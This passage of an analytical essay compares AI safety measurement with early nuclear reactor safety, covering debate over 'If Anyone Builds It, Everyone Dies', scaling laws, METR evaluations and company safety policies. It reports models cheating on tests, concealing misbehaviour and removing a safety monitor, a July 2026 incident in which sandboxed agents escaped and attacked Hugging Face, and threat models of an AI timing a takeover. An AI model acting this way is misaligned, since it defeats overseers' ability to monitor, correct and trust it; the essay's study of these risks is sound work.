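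Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the protections came from understanding. People had to know about slow neutrons to choose cadmium, and about delayed neutrons to expect that a man with an axe would be quick enough. This is a good reply, and with it they could still contrast understanding with empty ritual. But they would have to give up the contrast between understanding and engineering precautions, which in Chicago were parts of the same work.

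The Los Alamos accidents are harder to fit into this account. Daghlian and Slotin understood chain reactions but still died in criticality accidents. The laboratory then protected their successors with compulsory rules, many of which an inspector could have demanded without knowing the physics. Someone had to understand the physics to write useful rules, but the rules then protected both people who didn't understand it, such as workers in fuel plants, and people who did but were in a hurry.

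Tokaimura supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because there a formal safety review made the plant more dangerous by seeming to justify doing without an alarm.

### What do AI developers lack?

The book's chapter on how companies try to align AI is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science" (*Resources for Chapter 11*). The book describes modern AI as "grown" rather than "crafted". Engineers write a training program, which adjusts an enormous number of values inside the AI. Nobody sets these values by hand. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares told Spencer Greenberg that when an AI tries to escape during a laboratory test, nobody can find the line of code responsible and switch it off.

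Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks this distinction is too sharp. His *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares AI to Microsoft Windows, which has grown over decades to tens of millions of lines of code. Nobody fully understands Windows, and people still find security holes in it, but Microsoft can shape it and its customers can use it. Barak adds that hundreds of millions of people would not use AI products if developers lacked strong control over how those products behave.

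The Windows example shows that people can manage a system they only partly understand. But Microsoft fixes many of those holes after someone has found them, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that developers will have this chance with a superintelligence. Barak doesn't claim to have a theory like Fermi's. In the discussion below his review, he writes that current alignment methods will not scale and that researchers need new ones. So he accepts most of the fourth premise but disputes what follows from it.

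Soares also argues that good behavior in today's AI systems is weak evidence about their goals. He asks Greenberg's listeners to imagine watching early humans, who ate fairly well because they liked sugar and fat, and who had plenty of children. One observer might have thought that humans cared about reproducing. Another might have thought that they cared about other things that happened to lead to children, and would invent birth control once they could. Both theories fit what the observers saw. Soares says a helpful AI could likewise have the goals its developers wanted, or strange ones that happen to overlap with them during training. We can tell which theory is right only in cases where the two predict different behavior, and he thinks the odd failures of current systems point to strange goals.

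But if odd failures are evidence for strange goals, their absence must be evidence against such goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of tests would reveal an odd failure in 80% of AIs with strange goals and 40% of AIs with the intended ones. A clean result is then three times as likely from an AI with the intended goals (60% versus 20%). Good behavior on demanding tests is therefore some evidence that an AI has the intended goals, unless it can hide its failures.

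### The case for learning along the way

Barak's main objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares see AI in "binary" terms while its progress is continuous. If progress is continuous, he writes, "we have more than one chance to get it right." He expects developers to give AI longer and more important tasks over many generations of models, and to see accidents grow in size well before any that could kill everyone. Clara Collier similarly argues in her review for *Asterisk* magazine that even fast progress, if continuous, gives people "more than one shot at the goal". In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms (2025) quotes her review in order to rebut it.

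Other developers compare alignment to engineering that came before full theory. Chris Olah, an AI researcher, has drawn a chart of how hard alignment might be, with the steam engine near the easy end. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says that if developers only have to train away easily detectable problems, "we're very much up to that challenge". *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay that quotes him, draws a warning from the history of steam power. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which no steam pump had needed, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. A superintelligence might likewise need a safeguard that no weaker AI had needed, and its developers might not survive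 a failure caused by leaving it out.

A commenter on the essay replies that just because a new flaw could appear at any stage of development doesn't make one likely at every stage. If it did, nobody could ever take a confident step. The objection is fair, and the reactor record partly answers it. Surprises were common when engineers moved to much higher power, longer operation or untried conditions. Most were survivable, and Hanford's engineers recovered from theirs within months.

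Most of the published replies discuss AI and not the reactors, but Barak complains that the book describes nuclear accidents and never mentions the reactors that worked. The complaint doesn't fit the supplement, whose main nuclear example is a success, but he is right that a list of disasters is little evidence of how often they happen. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, raises the same problem with forecasts of doom, many of which have failed, from Malthus on population to the Y2K bug. He adds that a person can be a "serial doom-monger, and still be right".

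Yudkowsky answered Barak that the gap lies between failures people can learn from and failure that "kills the observer". Even if the transition between them is gradual, he wrote, lessons from the first kind still have to hold for the second. Harms compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid detected too late for a second attempt. Lessons from earlier spaceflight would all help, but people would still have only one try. He thinks studying weaker AI is useful practice on easier problems but doesn't provide extra attempts at the hard one.

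Fermi's group prepared by practicing on piles that could not become critical. The practice carried over because the real pile used the same lattices and obeyed the same law. The main dispute is whether practice with weak AI will carry over to a superintelligence, and counting the attempts doesn't settle it. Barak accepts that AI could cause extinction if it were deeply built into the world's infrastructure and all of it turned malicious at once. If things end badly, he expects people to have "had many shots and missed them all".

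### Where the comparison breaks

Neutrons don't behave differently when they are counted, but an AI that understands its situation might behave well because it is weak or being watched. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to testing a colleague, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. Bob may behave well in the town because the townspeople can still beat him up.

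One commenter on Barak's review imagines an AI whose chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day. The AI knows this and will act only when it believes the chance is 23%, so its developers see nothing wrong for 22 days. A careful company might trick the AI into thinking its chance is five points higher than it is. The AI would then act on day 18, when its real chance is 18%, and the company would probably catch it. But if the AI waits for 99%, the same trick provokes an attempt with a 94% chance of success. The commenter admits that nobody knows how an AI would decide when to act. If it made small attempts as soon as it had small chances, its developers would get plenty of warning. The warning from a pile doesn't depend on any such decision, because its counts rise as it nears the critical point.

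Barak thinks such perfect concealment is unlikely, because AIs would have to hide their aims without a single mistake while still making mistakes at everything else, and many copies from several companies would be running at once. If 1,000 copies each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving themselves away, there would be a 63% chance of catching at least one. But copies of the same model share its training and its flaws, so they could all fail to give a warning for the same reason, just as one flood can disable every diesel generator in a basement. Models from different companies would be a better check, unless their developers had trained them in much the same way.

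Yudkowsky and Soares list further differences in *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, and most of them make AI look like the harder problem. After a reactor explodes, people elsewhere can study it and do better, as the Soviet engineers did when they rebuilt their shutdown system. Nobody could do that after an AI killed everyone. This difference matters only if an AI disaster would kill everyone. A smaller one would leave survivors to learn from it, as Barak expects.

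They see one advantage for AI, which is that people who knew exactly what they were doing could choose how it thinks, while nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. They add that nobody is near that level of knowledge. Elsewhere they mention a drawback of changeable designs, that an AI's successors may work differently inside. A finding about one model may therefore be out of date for the next, whereas the graphite in Fermi's test piles absorbed neutrons the same way in a bigger pile. Barak, however, expects neighboring generations to be similar enough for the findings to carry over.

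It is also unclear whether AI has a threshold as sharp as the critical point. Another commenter on Barak's review points out that a gradual change can have an abrupt result, since a quantity that multiplies by less than one at each step dies out and one that multiplies by more than one grows without limit. A pile follows this rule, and if AI does too, smooth progress doesn't guarantee a smooth increase in danger. But physicists could say what multiplied in a pile and how to measure it. Harms says that the book's argument doesn't depend on AI rapidly improving itself, which would be the closest counterpart to a chain reaction. The threshold in the book's argument is the point at which an AI could defeat everyone else, which depends on their defenses as well as on the AI.

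Barak objects to treating takeover as a single event, because it would require several abilities, such as hacking and making biological weapons, that AI may acquire at different times. The chance of success would then rise gradually. But an AI could wait until its odds were good and then make a sudden attempt, so how sharp the threshold is may depend on the AI's decisions. The physics of a pile gives no information about those decisions.

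## Can AI developers measure their approach to danger as reactor builders did?

Fermi's group had three advantages as they approached the critical point. They knew from theory that R²/A would fall to zero there, their estimate of the critical layer improved as the pile grew, and they could always put the cadmium back. AI developers also take measurements to judge how close a model is to being dangerous, and some have promised to stop or slow down if the results reach certain levels. So far none of these measurements comes with all three advantages.

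### Scaling laws and perplexity

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. They score it by its loss, which is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

The loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. Formulas that describe this are called scaling laws, and a common one has the form

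loss = E + A / C^α

where C is the computing power used in training and the other three are constants that developers fit to small models. E is the lowest loss that any amount of computing could reach. With an α of 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing power cuts the part of the loss above E by about 11%. Developers can use such a curve to forecast the loss of a large model before they train it, much as Fermi forecast the size of his pile from small ones.

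But the curve doesn't predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's private figures for log-perplexity, another name for the loss, and proposed that developers use them to set common limits. The table draws on The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The middle column shows the typical probability a model assigns to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

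| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Large gains in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further "transformative" abilities, not yet seen |

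Between the first ChatGPT and a model that solves open problems in mathematics, the middle column rises by only about ten percentage points. Small changes in k matter just as much in a pile, but there we know from theory that the behavior changes at exactly k = 1. Scaling laws don't show how a model at 0.70 differs from one at 0.75. Developers learned what the earlier levels meant by training models and trying them out, so they are like a reactor crew that can forecast tomorrow's neutron count but doesn't know which count means the pile is critical.

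Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses. Companies use different test data, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. The most serious weakness for a safety limit is that a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer, which doesn't lower its perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist wants companies to stop at an agreed perplexity value until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to continue. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* added that the test for passing the first limit should focus on how well people can monitor a model. This is a reasonable way to set a limit without knowing where the danger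 lies, because passing it depends on the safeguards.

### Thresholds in company policies

Many developers have written policies that list dangerous abilities and set out what the company must do when a model acquires them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for such abilities, reviewed these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they set conditions for halting development and typically call for tests during training as well as before and after release.

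OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. If a model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, it reaches High, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model could create new ways of causing such harm, it reaches Critical, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

Some early policies also limited how much a company could scale up its models between tests. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework called for new tests at least every time effective computing power doubled. Anthropic's first policy, from the same year, allowed a fourfold increase between tests and aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a test would give warning well before a model became dangerous. Fermi similarly took readings between layers, but he could calculate roughly how many more layers his reactor needed to go critical, while the sixfold buffer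 was a guess about how quickly dangerous abilities appear.

The thresholds describe kinds of harm, so people have to judge whether test results show that a model has reached one. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI determined on August 7, 2026, that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cybersecurity abilities, and it applied its strictest controls without waiting to be sure. OpenAI was right to be cautious, because the measurement was imprecise.

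A company can also pass a threshold without noticing. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much the company's own AI was speeding up its research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. If METR's central estimate is right, Greenblatt underestimated the speedup, which is more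 dangerous than overestimating it.

### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, give the same tasks to an AI model, and fit a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with the time people need. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

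The newer figures are much less precise. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To see why, suppose a test has ten tasks that take people 8 hours and ten that take 16. If a model solves eight of the shorter tasks and two of the longer ones, its horizon is between 8 and 16 hours. A stronger model might solve all of the shorter tasks and nine of the longer ones, which would put its horizon above 16 hours, but how far above depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve the researchers assume. In May 2026 METR said that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons of more than 16 hours.

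A month later the model's behavior made the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods the task forbids. The result depended mainly on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
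|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The usual method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how well a model programs. But a model that gets its answer by breaking into the test has shown an ability that matters for safety, so this method may understate the danger.

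Unlike Fermi's estimates of the critical layer, METR's estimates of time horizons become less accurate as models improve, unless METR keeps adding harder tasks. There is also no theory for working out how long a horizon is dangerous.

Critics mostly argue that the time horizon makes AI look too capable. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people AI is compared with are a small, biased sample. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from OpenAI and Google in which the tasks AI completes in real research are much shorter than benchmarks suggest, and the gap is widening. If they are right, the time horizon is a bad forecast, but it errs on the safe side as a warning.

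Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time doesn't show whether a model is reliable. This is a good objection to using the horizon to predict which jobs AI can do. It matters less for danger, because a model can try again. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

### When a model reasons about the test

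METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI had reported cases of the model concealing misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that people had noticed this behavior, since they would probably notice worse behavior too. But it warned that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

A fall in observed misbehavior can therefore mean either that a model is safer or that it is better at hiding what it does. Fermi didn't face this ambiguity, because a fall in R²/A meant only that the pile was closer to criticality. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't determine which explanation is right, and that doing so would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

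Developers can reduce the problem. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and this reasoning often reveals an intention to cheat. METR credits OpenAI with not training its models to make this text look good, since that would pressure the models to hide their intentions.

### Are the measurements improving?

AI developers can do this in some ways. METR has developed a second measurement, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and an AI would make the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and the best model made training about 1.5% faster. Because the test measures the amount of improvement instead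 of a pass or a fail, a strong model can't exhaust it by solving every task. The test still misses some things, and it covers one narrow kind of research.

Developers also correct their tests after failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that employees used on a limited basis for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, then built new tests and a monitoring system. When it replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the rest to be minor.

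Barak expects this kind of learning, and it worked because the early failures were small. But replaying known failures shows only that the monitors can catch similar ones. The last BORAX-I test surprised its crew even though it followed more than two hundred others.

### The July 2026 incident

Measuring a dangerous ability can be dangerous, as it was at Los Alamos. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The models worked as agents that could run programs and take many steps on their own. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

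The agents found ways to communicate, got out onto the internet, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that took part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were mostly trying to cheat on the exercises. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

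OpenAI had warnings weeks before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on June 27 led responders to the agents' message board, but on-call staff advised them that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, the company repaired the affected service and resumed testing, though its leaders didn't understand how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

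Daghlian got the warning from his counters a moment too late. OpenAI had plenty of time, but no rule forced anyone to stop. It also had a system that monitored models' chains of thought in many other settings, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that the normal instructions and software around a model could make it more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during these exercises. Zinn made a similar choice when he disconnected EBR-I's automatic shutdown devices. There can be good reasons to remove a safeguard for a test, but the remaining protections then have to be stronger. EBR-I was a small reactor in a desert, while OpenAI's sandboxes shared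 a service that could reach the internet.

OpenAI could lock away the model, but it couldn't undo the break-in. Its response also took days, while Fermi's safety rods took about two seconds. The company noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and reported that it had shut down the main model's family by July 23, then found another version still running and stopped it on July 29.

### New rules and old precautions

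After the incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to software tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it uses to run the monitored models. It also trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

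These changes resemble the rules that followed Slotin's death, which made existing precautions compulsory and moved people farther from the experiments. A distance of a quarter of a mile protected the operators whatever the uranium did, but a sandbox has to withstand a model that may search it for weaknesses. OpenAI therefore has its strongest models try to break out of its new system, though a system that resists them may not resist the next model.

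Outsiders can check only part of this account. METR's report comes from three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. They had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable for much of the reading, and OpenAI could redact information that wasn't public. METR says that, apart from what the report notes, the company removed nothing important to its conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents, including whether particular training runs caused the behavior. Looking for causes would help, because an investigator who only describes a failure can't say whether the planned fix will prevent another.

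### Do AI safeguards fail independently?

In November 2026 OpenAI described its protections as defense in depth, with four layers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. As the model gains access, the company relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding software.

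Layers of safeguards multiply protection only if they fail for different reasons. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven alignment techniques with seven ways they can fail, to see how much the failures overlap. Such a comparison can identify shared weaknesses, but it can't replace data on how often layers fail together.

In July, OpenAI treated the exercises as an internal test, so it ran them without its customer safeguards or monitors. That one decision removed several layers of protection and left only the sandbox for the agents to get past. The company's technical report concludes that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

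AI developers may find it difficult to measure their approach to danger because their monitors are often AI systems too. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If a monitor has similar training to the model it watches, it may also have the same blind spots.

A model can also interfere with the layer that monitors it. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed in October that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. METR found that agents in the July incident had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the records its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be true if they concern different records, but it is unclear from the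 reports whether they do. The fire at Browns Ferry disabled both sets of cables because they were close together, but an AI agent might look for a second safeguard even if it were kept separate from the first.

### Safety cases before training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behavior. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company says these documents should ideally become safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal would extend the idea to training, which makes sense after an incident involving a model the company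 never meant to release.

According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines require someone from another team to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Developers should track whether models recognize tests and change their behavior. If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, training must stop automatically. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

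OpenAI calls safety cases a "north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. An analyst who checks a tank of uranium solution can calculate k, correct it for known errors and subtract a margin. Nobody has an equivalent of k for AI, so a developer has to argue from test results, the strength of the sandbox and the record of the monitors, any of which may not hold for the next model.

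The vetoes would still be an improvement on Chicago in 1942, when Compton didn't tell anyone who might have refused permission for the reactor experiment. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to run the training. OpenAI would give auditors enough access to check the argument, though at Tokaimura even a government review approved a plant without a criticality alarm. OpenAI's guidelines include one useful protection against that kind of mistake. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a hole in the sandbox, the company must start a plan to pause every training run that depends on that safety case.
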